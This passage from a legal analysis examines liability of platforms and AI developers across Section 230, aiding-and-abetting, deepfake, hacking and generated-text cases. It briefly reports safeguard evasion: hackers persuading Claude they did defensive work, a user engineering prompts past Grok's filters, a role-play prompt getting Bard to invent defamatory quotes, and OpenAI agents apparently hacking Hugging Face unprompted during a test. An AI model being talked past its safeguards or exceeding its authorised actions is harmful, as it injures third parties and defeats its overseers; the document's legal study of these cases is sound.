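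That ruling, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, was about aiding and abetting. The plaintiffs said the companies had known for years that the Islamic State was using their services and had done too little to stop it. Justice Thomas, writing for a unanimous Court, held that this was not enough, because a defendant aids and abets a wrong only by taking part in it consciously and culpably. The Islamic State's supporters had opened accounts on the same terms as everyone else, and the companies' software had matched their posts to interested users as it did with any other posts. After that, the companies had mostly stood back. Thomas compared them to phone companies and email providers, which the law does not usually treat as accomplices of customers who plan crimes.

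Providers of general services can still be liable for aiding and abetting after *Taamneh*. Thomas explained that the more a defendant knew, the less assistance a plaintiff has to prove, and vice versa. A platform that deliberately selected a terrorist group's posts for promotion might be liable, and so might a company that supplied an ordinary service in an unusual way or sold something unusually dangerous. The decision interprets a single federal statute, so state courts can read their own law on aiding and abetting differently, although Thomas drew on common-law principles that many of them share.

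In March 2026 the Court went further in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music*, a copyright case against an internet provider. According to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026), the music companies relied on more than 163,000 notices about subscribers sharing music illegally, and argued that Cox had kept repeat offenders online for their fees while cutting off people who did not pay. A jury awarded $1 billion. The appeals court ordered the damages recalculated but left Cox liable for contributing to its customers' infringement.

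The Supreme Court reversed the finding of liability. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* explains that a provider is liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. The copyright owner can prove intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it. All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected to limiting liability to those two situations. According to an intellectual property lawyers' association summary, AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026), she argued that other kinds of secondary liability remain available.

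*Cox* matters here because Cox had notices about particular accounts, whereas the plaintiffs in *Taamneh* could show only that the companies knew in general about terrorists on their platforms. Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability* describes potential implications for generative AI services. *Cox* does not govern fraud, which has its own rules under state law. But if state courts borrowed its approach, the complaint from the pensioner's daughter would no longer be enough to make a company liable for leaving the fraudster's account open. She would need evidence that the company wanted the fraud to happen or had built its service for fraud.

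### *Moody* and the platform's own speech

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned the First Amendment, not Section 230. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, challenged Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms could remove or demote users' posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws might cover. But the majority also said that a platform makes "expressive choices" when it applies its own standards to decide which posts to display and in what order, and that the First Amendment protects those choices much as it protects a newspaper editor's.

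The majority set aside feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the opinion but wrote separately about such feeds because she doubted that every algorithm expresses something. A company that tells its software to bury posts supporting a certain cause has taken a position, but it is less obvious that a company has said anything when its software shows users what they seem likely to enjoy. Barrett also considered owners who tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let it decide what is hateful. She asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights has then chosen to exclude a particular message.

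Nylah Anderson was ten when TikTok's feed recommended a video of the "Blackout Challenge", in which people film themselves choking themselves. She tried it and died, and her mother sued. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit relied on *Moody*, which the platforms had won, and reasoned that a curated feed is the platform's own expressive activity. TikTok's recommendation was therefore its own information and fell outside Section 230, even though another user had made the video. The court added that TikTok might look more like a store of other people's videos if Nylah had found this one by searching.

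The reasoning moves too quickly from First Amendment law to Section 230. A newspaper expresses something by choosing which readers' letters to print, but the letters are still the readers' words. If editorial control turned users' posts into the platform's own content, Section 230 would not protect even a service like Prodigy, whose case prompted the law. A better defence of *Anderson* is Katzmann's point that a recommendation carries a separate message. A mother could then sue TikTok for recommending a choking video to a ten-year-old, but not for hosting it.

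The Fourth Circuit took the opposite view in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025). M.P.'s father was the pastor of a Charleston church, where Dylann Roof murdered him and eight other people in 2015. She alleged that Facebook's algorithms had fed Roof racist material and helped to radicalise him. The court compared ranking posts to a newspaper's choice of front-page stories and held that Section 230 barred her claims. It also found that she had not alleged a close enough connection between Roof's use of Facebook and the murders, so she would have lost even under *Anderson*.

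The Ninth Circuit's *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026) may be the most revealing decision on this question, because the judges disliked their own ruling. Two Rohingya women, members of a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar, sought at least $150 billion on behalf of a class of refugees. They alleged that Facebook's algorithm promoted hateful posts because people reacted to them, and that the reactions encouraged users to write more of the same. The court followed *Dyroff* and dismissed the case because the algorithm had not treated posts against the Rohingya differently from any others, and nothing in Facebook's design had contributed to what made those posts unlawful.

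All three judges then wrote or joined concurring opinions saying that the court's precedents had stretched Section 230 too far. Judge Marsha Berzon, joined by Judge William Fletcher, thought *Anderson* was correct and would have let the claims proceed. One of her examples was *Calise v. Meta* (2024), which resembles the pensioner's case. Facebook users alleged that fraudulent advertisements had harmed them and that Meta had sought business from the disreputable advertisers responsible. The court held that checking advertisements is a publisher's work.

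Judge Ryan Nelson agreed that the precedents were wrong but wanted to reconsider them in a case about a newer, personalised algorithm. He conceded that nobody has worked out how speech under the First Amendment relates to a platform's "own" content under Section 230. He also doubted that Facebook is a "product", so he expected these plaintiffs to lose anyway.

Goldman, in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, thought this was a straightforward case for applying the statute. Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Apply Equally To Algorithmic Recommendations* (2026) defends the same reading. The women asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, and Meta opposed the request in June 2026 (Curley, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*, 2026).

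### The Buffalo shooting

In May 2022 Payton Gendron murdered ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Survivors and victims' relatives sued several platforms, alleging that their design had addicted him and fed him racist conspiracy theories. A trial judge let the claims go forward. In 2025 the Appellate Division, Fourth Department, dismissed them by three votes to two in *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc*.

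The majority relied on Section 230, but it also responded to *Anderson*, which held that a recommendation is the platform's own speech. The majority reasoned that the First Amendment would then protect the platform, so the platform would win whether the recommendation was its own speech or somebody else's content. This goes too far as a general rule, because the First Amendment allows tort claims over some speech, such as fraud and defamation. Still, a plaintiff who avoids Section 230 by calling a recommendation the platform's own speech should expect a First Amendment defence.

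In November 2026, New York's highest court voted four to three to uphold the dismissal of claims against Meta, Google's parent company and Reddit over the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting. The majority held that the plaintiffs had not shown the murders to be a "natural and foreseeable consequence" of the platforms' design, according to *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting* (Peltz, 2026). The dissenting judges would have let the case continue, and pointed to a diary in which the gunman, Gendron, called himself an online "addict". *Appeals court upholds dismissal of social media claims* (WXXI News, 2026) describes the wider questions of corporate liability and free expression as unresolved.

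Foreseeability is a better ground for the decision than Section 230 because it concerns the harm rather than how to label a recommendation, but it is less predictable. Very few of the many people who see extreme posts commit murder, which favours the platforms. But the plaintiffs could answer that a company that sends such posts to millions of people should expect a few to act on them.

### Juries and the states

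Other plaintiffs have avoided the dispute over recommendations by challenging features that work the same way whatever users post. This approach succeeded in *Lemmon v. Snap*. In October 2024 a Massachusetts trial judge allowed *Massachusetts v. Meta* to continue because it concerned features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications, along with Meta's own statements about safety.

Two juries reached verdicts in March 2026. In Los Angeles, a young woman known in court as K.G.M. claimed that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child and damaged her mental health. The jury found that both companies had been negligent in designing or running their platforms and had failed to warn of the danger. It awarded her $3 million in compensation, 70% from Meta and the rest from YouTube, and another $3 million in punitive damages. Because of Section 230, jurors had to disregard the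 content of the posts and videos she had seen.

New Mexico accused Meta of misleading the public about the safety of its platforms while adults used them to sexually exploit children. A jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law and set penalties of $375 million. This case is closer to misuse than K.G.M.'s because other users committed the crimes. But the state was suing over what Meta had told the public, so it did not have to treat Meta as the abusers' accomplice or as the publisher of their messages.

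A much larger case ended in August 2026, a week after trial began in federal court in Oakland. It alleged that Meta had built Facebook and Instagram to keep children using them compulsively and had lied about the risks. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the terms, which needed the court's approval. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either restriction. They can also choose a feed not personalised by an algorithm. An independent auditor will check that Meta complies.

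Meta's firm obligation is $12.19 billion over ten years, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026), less than the $17 billion or $18 billion reported in headlines. It will pay the full $17.1 billion only if other platforms accept similar terms. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, so the settlement sets no precedent on whether a recommendation is a platform's own conduct. Thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026).

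The legal basis for these design claims is not secure either. Meta has asked the Supreme Court to review a Nevada ruling that let similar claims proceed, arguing that Section 230 and the First Amendment both bar them (MediaPost, *Meta To SCOTUS*, 2026).

### From promoting a post to writing one

If choosing a video for someone can be a company's own conduct, composing a letter seems an easier case. TikTok selected the Blackout Challenge video but did not film it, whereas the model in the letter-writing app produces the sentences that deceive the pensioner. Even the majority opinion in *Force* partly supports her case. It stressed that Facebook neither edited users' posts nor suggested edits, and contrasted Facebook with LeadClick, an advertising company that had lost its protection after telling advertisers how to adjust the claims in fake news stories about weight-loss products. A model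 that rewrites a fraudster's draft to make it more convincing is more like LeadClick than Facebook.

In other respects the developer is in a better position than TikTok. A feed sends people things they did not request, which is a large part of why *Anderson* treated the recommendation as TikTok's own act. A chatbot responds to requests, and the fraudster asked for the letters much as a user might search for a video. He chose the pensioner as his victim without using the developer's software.

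Even without Section 230, a court would still have to decide whether the developer aided and abetted the fraud under *Taamneh*. The fraudster signed up on the same terms as millions of honest customers, and nobody at the company singled him out for help. The pensioner's lawyer could reply that the model tailored each letter to the fraudster's lie. That is more assistance than Twitter gave the Islamic State, so under Justice Thomas's reasoning the pensioner should need less proof that the developer knew about the fraud. She would still need some, and a developer that forbids fraud and has never seen the letters has not consciously taken part in it. A company that sold a model specifically for writing scams could be liable, even under *Cox*.

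If the user lures the pensioner somewhere and beats her, *Taamneh* and *Cox* matter less, because negligence doesn't require the company to have known about the particular wrongdoer. The developer might rely on the Buffalo decision and argue that the attack was not a foreseeable result of how it designed its model. That argument would be weaker than Meta's if the user had told the model what the messages were for, and stronger if he had asked only for a friendly invitation to lunch.

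## Deepfakes, fraud and hacking, and how far developers control use, 2022 to 2026

To show that the developer was careless, the pensioner has to name something it should have done to stop the fraudster. The steps she can name depend partly on how the developer released its model. In the example, it sells access to the small firm that runs the letter-writing app. It could instead have run the app itself, or published the model's weights (its trained parameters) so that anyone could download the model and run it without the developer's help.

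### Three kinds of release

| What the developer can do | Its own app | Access sold to deployers | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave dangerous material out of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes, before release |
| Train the model to refuse harmful requests | Yes | Yes | Yes, but others can train the refusals away |
| Filter requests and answers | Yes | Yes, and so can the deployer | Only if whoever runs the model keeps the filter |
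| Watch accounts for suspicious patterns | Yes | Partly, because the deployer knows the users | No |
| Ban a user | Yes | Often only through the deployer | No |
| Report a user to the police | Yes | Often only with the deployer's help | No |
| Correct or withdraw the model | Yes | Yes | No, because copies remain |

A company that runs its own service has the most control, but may use it only after some harm has happened. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described such a case in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Hackers whom it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding tool against about thirty organisations, after persuading the model that they were doing defensive security work. Anthropic noticed the pattern, banned the accounts and told the victims and the authorities. By then a few of the break-ins had succeeded. (When a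 developer should report a user to the police is a central issue in the lawsuits over shootings.)

Refusals are a weak protection against fraud, because a letter about a fake investment can be word for word the same as a letter about a real one. Monitoring accounts is more promising, because two hundred nearly identical letters to elderly strangers look suspicious even when each letter looks innocent by itself. But when a developer sells access to a small firm that builds its own product on the model, a fraudster's requests arrive under the firm's account, mixed with those of honest customers. The developer may not be able to tell which requests came from the same person. The firm can, but it may have too few employees for a fraud team.

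Victims who have seen only a finished deepfake video, an AI-made imitation of a real person, usually cannot tell whose model was used to make it. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of the firm's finance chief and other colleagues. If the fraudsters ran an open-weight model on their own computer, there are no account records for a court to demand.

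### Grok's sexual images

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, trained the chatbot Grok, offered it directly to the public and owned X, the social network on which Grok posted its pictures. It was developer, deployer and host at once, so it could not say that the safeguards were another company's job.

From late December 2025, people on X asked Grok to "undress" women and children in photographs, and Grok posted the altered pictures publicly. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) reports that Musk promoted the trend at one point. Grok also had a "spicy mode" for explicit content. ConsumerAffairs' *California orders xAI's Grok to halt alleged deepfake abuse* reports that, according to California officials, xAI had promoted this mode as a marketing tool.

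The North Carolina Department of Justice cites a New York Times count of 4.4 million images that Grok generated and posted in nine days, at least 41% of them sexualised images of women. That comes to about 1.8 million images, or 8,400 an hour. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (2026) cites another analysis, which found about 6,700 sexually suggestive images an hour over a single 24-hour period. The estimates are fairly close, given their different categories and periods. Neither is a count of unlawful images, since some may have shown invented people or consenting adults. The Times figure also leaves out images that users generated privately.

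X at first put the responsibility on users. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes a statement from X's Safety account warning that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. X then limited Grok's image tools to paying subscribers, and in mid-January the Safety account said Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. North Carolina's attorney general thought xAI's measures had reduced the number of sexualised images but wanted a complete ban.

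This quick change may hurt xAI in court, because if the company could block such edits within weeks of the outcry, it could probably have blocked them before launch. Federal courts do not let a plaintiff use a later repair to prove that the defendant was careless, but they may admit it to prove that a safer design was feasible if the defendant disputes that.

According to the D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood*, 35 attorneys general asked xAI in January to make Grok incapable of producing such images, delete the existing ones, act against the users responsible, and let everyone on X decide whether Grok may edit their content. The last request would protect people who have never used Grok, who make up most of the victims. xAI could do all four because it ran both the model and the social network. The developer of an open-weight model could have attempted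 only the first, and would have had to do so before release.

The lawsuits against xAI mostly concern its own decisions. A January class action alleges that xAI, unlike Google and OpenAI, did not filter sexual and abusive material out of its training data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*. Three minors sued xAI in March under laws on child sexual abuse material and California's unfair competition law, according to Mealey's *Minors Sue XAI Over Grok’s Alleged Creation Of Illegal Nude Images* (2026).

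A later complaint makes the more serious accusation that xAI knowingly lets Grok create abusive images and then uses them to train the model further (Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*). If the plaintiff can prove this, xAI will find it hard to compare itself to the passive platforms in *Taamneh*.

On November 23, 2026, Oregon and Virginia sued Musk's companies, including SpaceX, which xAI had joined by then. The states are suing under consumer protection laws (Chen, 2026, *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes*). They argue that the companies avoided safeguards when they designed and launched Grok (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). This argument goes further than New Mexico's consumer protection case against Meta, which was about the company's public statements.

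xAI has also gone to court itself. In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man, alleging that he had used Grok to generate child sexual abuse material in breach of its terms of service. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, describes the case as apparently the first that an AI company has brought against a user over its own system's output. xAI says the man engineered his prompts to defeat Grok's safeguards. If so, he is the kind of sophisticated attacker whose conduct might relieve a developer of liability. But that argument does little for xAI over the January images, which users obtained by asking in public.

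In Britain, the regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X in January 2026. It can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. In October, Ofcom (2026) published an update on the Grok investigation and its findings on how X handles reports of hate and terror content. Ofcom can use its powers over online services without a victim having to prove that better safeguards would have prevented her injury.

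### Abuse with downloaded image models

Sexual deepfakes were a problem well before Grok. In August 2022 Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image model that runs on a good home computer. A 2023 report by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images, found that users of one dark-web forum had posted 20,254 AI-generated images there in a month. Analysts assessed 11,108 of them and judged that 2,978 broke British law. The charity warned that offenders could download everything they needed and make images offline, where nobody could detect them.

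By the estimates above, Grok produced that many sexualised images in about three hours. The comparison is rough, because the forum's images were typically far worse. Still, it suggests that open-weight models are not always more dangerous than hosted ones, which are safer only if the companies running them use the control they have. Running a downloaded model takes some skill and effort, while anyone on X could use Grok by typing a sentence.

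When a developer releases a model's weights, its most important decision is what to leave out of the training data, because users can't simply undo that omission by changing a setting. But they can train the downloaded model further on the missing material and share the result. Some modified models on the dark web are made specifically to produce child abuse images. It is much easier to blame the people who made them than the original developer, but those people are also much harder to find.

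### Criminal liability in Germany

*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) examines how much each of these differences should matter. Two German prosecutors and two legal scholars assessed an invented case separately, then resolved their disagreements through discussion. In the basic version, a user in Germany downloads a general-purpose model and uses it to make realistic child abuse images. The developer used the best available safeguards in training but has no control after the download. The team then varied eleven features of the case.

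In every version, the user is the main offender. The person responsible for the model may be guilty of aiding the user, but only if that person acted intentionally. German criminal law punishes individuals, not companies, so the defendant would be an executive, a researcher or an independent programmer. Intention includes knowingly accepting the risk that someone will commit the crime. That is easier to prove than the conscious, culpable participation the US Supreme Court required in *Taamneh*.

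If another party has modified the model, responsibility for aiding a crime shifts mainly to whoever modified it last, because the original developer is further removed from the crime. That developer may still be liable if its contribution made the misuse possible. Legislatures have begun to write rules about modified models.

Good safeguards make a conviction for aiding unlikely, while missing or outdated ones suggest that the provider accepted the risk. A hosted model needs up-to-date safeguards at every request, and a downloadable model needs them whenever someone downloads it. So a researcher who published a well-protected model in 2024 and never updated its safeguards could face legal trouble if someone downloads it in 2026.

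A provider does not commit a crime by storing users' images if it does not know they are illegal and acts promptly once it finds out. Sharing or selling them is riskier. A provider that knowingly sold a collection of users' prompts and outputs containing abuse images could be guilty of distributing those images as a main offender, not just as an aider.

The analysis is least convincing on terms of use. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues reasonably conclude that a clause forbidding abuse images does not protect the provider. They add that prosecutors could use the clause as evidence that the provider foresaw the risk and accepted it. The clause is evidence of foresight, but a provider that forbids something has not obviously accepted it, especially if it also has working filters. Their reading might also lead a cautious lawyer to give the unhelpful advice to leave the clause out.

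They recommend hosting models rather than releasing them for download, since a host can improve its filters and shut the service down. But a host also knows more about what its users do, which can give it more duties to act and so a reason to avoid knowing. The same problem arose in *Zeran* and in US aiding-and-abetting law. German law reduces this incentive by treating poor safeguards as possible evidence of intent.

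All of this is untested, and Mojica-Hanke and colleagues knew of no criminal case against a provider of generative AI. A loose precedent involves CompuServe, which won the *Cubby* case in New York. In 1998 a Munich court gave the head of its German subsidiary a suspended two-year prison sentence because customers had accessed child abuse images through the service. A higher court overturned the conviction the following year.

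### Hacking and safer training data

Hacking is the best test so far of whether a developer can make an open-weight model safer before release. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. A developer can act against resold access by checking its customers and closing accounts, but it can do nothing further about an open model that attackers have already downloaded.

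The centre considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel. It thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. A developer would cite this in its defence. In most states, a victim's own carelessness reduces the damages it can recover.

The Chinese developer Moonshot tried to limit the use of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, for hacking. The company removed cyberattack material from the training data, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous Kimi model had scored 33%.

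This is useful evidence for a plaintiff who needs to show that a safer design was feasible. A commercial developer removed the material, and the model does not seem to have performed much worse as a result. Sebastian Raschka noted in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that in early December it led all open-weight models on an independent index.

But the gain in safety was small. The improvement in the model's general abilities outweighed the filtering many times over, probably because much of hacking is ordinary programming. Suppose the filtered model can do only hacking tasks that the unfiltered one could also do. The share of tasks that filtering prevents is then

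(90.5 − 81) / 90.5 ≈ 10%

or about one in ten. A test score is not a rate of real attacks, and filtering may do more to stop unskilled hackers than these numbers suggest. Taken at face value, though, they create an awkward problem for negligence law. Preventing a tenth of a very large loss could easily be worth the cost, so a jury might find a developer careless for not filtering. Yet a hacked hospital must show that filtering would more likely than not have prevented the attack on it, and the odds would be nine to one against. The developer could be careless towards everyone and liable to no one.

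Filtering would look better to a court if combined with other measures, but most of those require the developer to host the model. A plaintiff could argue that the safer design was not to publish the weights. That is a much bigger demand, because it would deprive every honest user of the open version, and a jury would have to weigh their loss against the harm from misuse.

### Who "accesses" a computer

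An AI agent carries out tasks itself instead of just writing text, so when a user tells one to break into a company's network, the developer's software performs the break-in. The federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. In a dispute about shopping, the Ninth Circuit had to decide in August 2026 who "whoever" refers to.

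The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an optional assistant that can find and buy things for the user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep its agents off Amazon's store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon block it, and Amazon sued. In March 2026, a trial judge ordered Perplexity to stop, but the Ninth Circuit threw out the order in *Amazon v. Perplexity*.

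The court reasoned that "whoever" means a person, and that the assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The user was therefore the one accessing Amazon. The decision rested heavily on how Comet works. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity and receives instructions about where to click. Only the browser, on the user's computer, exchanges data with Amazon. The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal charges for using an agent. In September the court left its ruling in place after Amazon asked for a rehearing, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

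On this reasoning, a hacker who directs an agent from his own computer would be the one who breaks in. Ropes & Gray suggest that the result might differ if the agent runs on the developer's servers and contacts the victim's network directly. If so, the ruling protects developers most when they publish a model's weights and have no further control over it.

Goldman doubts that courts will find it easy to separate a software provider's actions from its users'. In comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), he expects courts to examine exactly what the provider does to help its users and, past some undefined point, to treat the provider as the one acting. He mentions a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy up seats, and wonders whether the Ninth Circuit's reasoning would have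 required Ticketmaster to sue the brokers instead.

The statute also requires intent, which matters when an agent breaks in without anyone telling it to. Reed and colleagues note that an agent's user chooses the goal but leaves the means to the agent. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI repository Hugging Face during a test, with no outside user involved. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports a general view that this probably broke no hacking law, partly because no human had decided to break in.

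The Ninth Circuit expressly did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what its assistant does. A company that is hacked could therefore still sue the developer for negligence, which does not require intent. If the company lost only money, it would face the same rule on purely financial loss as the pensioner.

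## Whether Section 230 covers generated text, 2022 to 2026

Even if the pensioner has a good claim against the developer, Section 230 might end her lawsuit at the start. The defence covers only information from another information content provider. The fraudster typed a sentence or two into the letter-writing app and the model produced a page, so the developer would have to persuade a court that the page came from the fraudster. Lawyers have argued about this since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and courts have only begun to rule on it.

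### How a language model writes

The developer first trains the model on an enormous collection of text, nearly all of it written by people with no connection to the developer. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) explain in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* that the model learns from this text to predict which word or phrase is likely to come next. The developer then trains it to follow instructions using thousands or even millions of sample requests and answers, often paying contractors to write the answers. People also rate the model's replies, and the developer trains it further to give the kind they prefer.

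When the fraudster sends a request, the model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If the letter so far reads "Your savings are completely", the model might give "safe" a probability of 60% and "secure" 25%. The probability of a whole letter is the product of all these steps:

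P(letter | request) = P(t₁ | request) × P(t₂ | request, t₁) × P(t₃ | request, t₁, t₂) × …

where t₁ is the first token, t₂ the second and so on. A one-page letter takes several hundred steps.

Both sides find support in this process. The request appears in every term of the formula, so the fraudster influenced every word, and the probabilities come from patterns in other people's writing. But the developer shaped those probabilities when it chose the training text, paid for the sample answers and decided what the raters should reward. The model also did not look the letter up, and nobody had written it before, although models do sometimes reproduce passages word for word, especially ones that appeared often in training.

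### The case for coverage

In Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023), Jess Miers, then a lawyer at the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, argued for protecting developers, mainly because ChatGPT writes nothing until a user asks. She compared it to the "Additional Comments" box on Roommates.com, which was a neutral tool because the company did not encourage anyone to write something unlawful there. OpenAI does not encourage unlawful requests either, and it trains ChatGPT to refuse many of them.

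Miers also argued that a model's material comes from third parties, as a search engine's does. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man searched for his own name on Google and found a preview that ran together parts of two neighbouring entries in a list of court cases. It put his name beside the words "indecency with a child", which came from a case he had nothing to do with. The Sixth Circuit held that Section 230 protected Google, which had only reproduced text from someone else's page. A New Jersey federal court took a similar view of automatic search suggestions, reasoning that they show only what other people have connected with a name.

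The comparison with search is weak, because a search preview contains only words already on a page. Miers seems to have recognised this. In a comment below her article, she wrote that the argument about remixing other people's content was weaker than the argument that the user creates the content by asking for it. In *Authorbots* (2023), Bambauer and Surdeanu also thought that Section 230 was likely to protect the companies.

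Miers also argued that because users can ask for anything, a developer without immunity would have to guard against every harmful request, and a plaintiff could even type a malicious prompt just to create grounds for a lawsuit. Perault (2023), in *Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT*, disagreed with her about the law but shared her worry about the consequences. He expected companies to block lawful speech as a precaution, limit where they offered their models, and perhaps withdraw from some states. Small firms would suffer most because they could not afford the lawyers.

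Companies have kept releasing models without knowing whether Section 230 protects them, so the risk seems bearable, at least for large companies. The immunity may also save less money than it used to. Cope (2026) reports a decision that a company cannot appeal immediately when a trial judge rejects its Section 230 defence (*Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*).

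### The case against

Perault relied on the words "in part" in the statute's definition of an information content provider. He found it hard to imagine a court deciding that a model plays no part in creating text it drafts on request. Twitter, by contrast, does not write its users' tweets. He thought a company might keep its protection if it used a model only to rank search results or highlight passages in them.

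Miers's point about the user does not resolve this. The fraudster helped to create the letter, but a letter can have more than one creator. A ghostwriter and the person who tells them what to write are both responsible for the book.

In *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT* (The Volokh Conspiracy), part of the longer paper *Large Libel Models?*, Volokh considers whether Section 230 covers generated text because its words come from training data. He points out that people also take almost all their words from elsewhere. He argues that Section 230 would not protect a blogger who copied each word from a different web page and arranged them into a false accusation.

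Volokh adds that this is fair because readers may trust a statement more when it comes from the program, and because immunity would leave someone libelled by a chatbot with nobody to sue. Neither reason helps the pensioner much, because she probably does not know that a model wrote the letter, and she can sue the fraudster if she finds him. But Volokh's reading of the statute does not depend on these reasons, and it applies to fraud as much as to libel.

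A developer could argue that the chatbot is the other information content provider. Brown (2026), in *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, raises this possibility and notes that it might leave nobody liable. But the statute defines an information content provider as a "person or entity", and a model is not a legal person. The Ninth Circuit's decision in the Perplexity case also points against the idea, although it concerned a different statute. If an AI assistant is a tool when it visits a website, it is probably not an independent author when it writes a letter.

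Cox and Wyden, who proposed Section 230, have sided with Perault, as Techdirt's *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill* acknowledges. Cox said in 2023 that the statute "will not be a defense" for content that ChatGPT creates. Judges usually give little weight to what legislators say about a law decades after passing it, so their support matters less than the statute's text.

Commentators also often quote Justice Gorsuch, who said at the *Gonzalez* hearing in February 2023 that AI now generates poetry and polemics, that this goes beyond "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content", and that "that is not protected". But the fuller transcript that Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley reproduce shows that he was restating a lawyer's argument to set up a question about YouTube's recommendations. He continued, "Let's assume that's right". The remark is still useful because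 he took its verbs from Section 230, whose definitions extend to software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content" but do not mention composing it.

Miers, now a law professor at the University of Akron, has since changed her mind. She told Brown that developers' editorial choices shape what their chatbots write, which makes the companies "at least partial 'creators'" and puts them outside Section 230. She would prefer a new immunity designed for generative AI, and thinks liability is hard to justify when a company had reasonable safeguards and the user deliberately got around them. Her shift has made the argument over newly composed text rather one-sided, but much of what models produce is only partly new, which is a harder problem.

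### Four kinds of output

Under the material contribution test, a company that adds to a user's content loses Section 230 protection only if the addition helped make the content unlawful. Section 230 can therefore protect a developer from liability for one of a model's answers but not for another.

A verbatim quotation is the easiest case for the developer. Suppose a user asks about a dentist, and the model quotes a web page that falsely says she lost her licence. The page's author wrote the falsehood, so the developer is in much the same position as Google in *O'Kroley*.

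Section 230 less clearly protects a misleading extract. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley describe a Google search about how to help someone having a seizure. Google's software displayed a website's list of things *not* to do as if it were the advice. They think a court might refuse to protect Google, since its own selection caused the danger. *O'Kroley* gives some support for the opposite view, because there too the false impression came from how the software had cut the text.

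In 2023, Google's Bard chatbot refused to answer a simple question about what Henderson had been accused of. When the request began by telling Bard to be a great private investigator, it produced false allegations of academic misconduct and quoted remarks that Henderson had never made. Because Bard had invented those remarks, Google could not have attributed them to anyone else.

Section 230 should protect an AI summary if the unlawful content was already in the original page. If the page says that a dentist lost her licence and the model repeats this more briefly, it has only digested the page, and Volokh accepts that Section 230 may still apply. But if the page says that a tribunal cleared her and the summary says that it struck her off, the model has introduced the falsehood. A judge would have to compare the two texts to tell the difference, but this will often be quick, so the defence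 could still end some lawsuits early. In August 2026, Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* described the treatment of AI summaries as an issue that courts had not yet decided.

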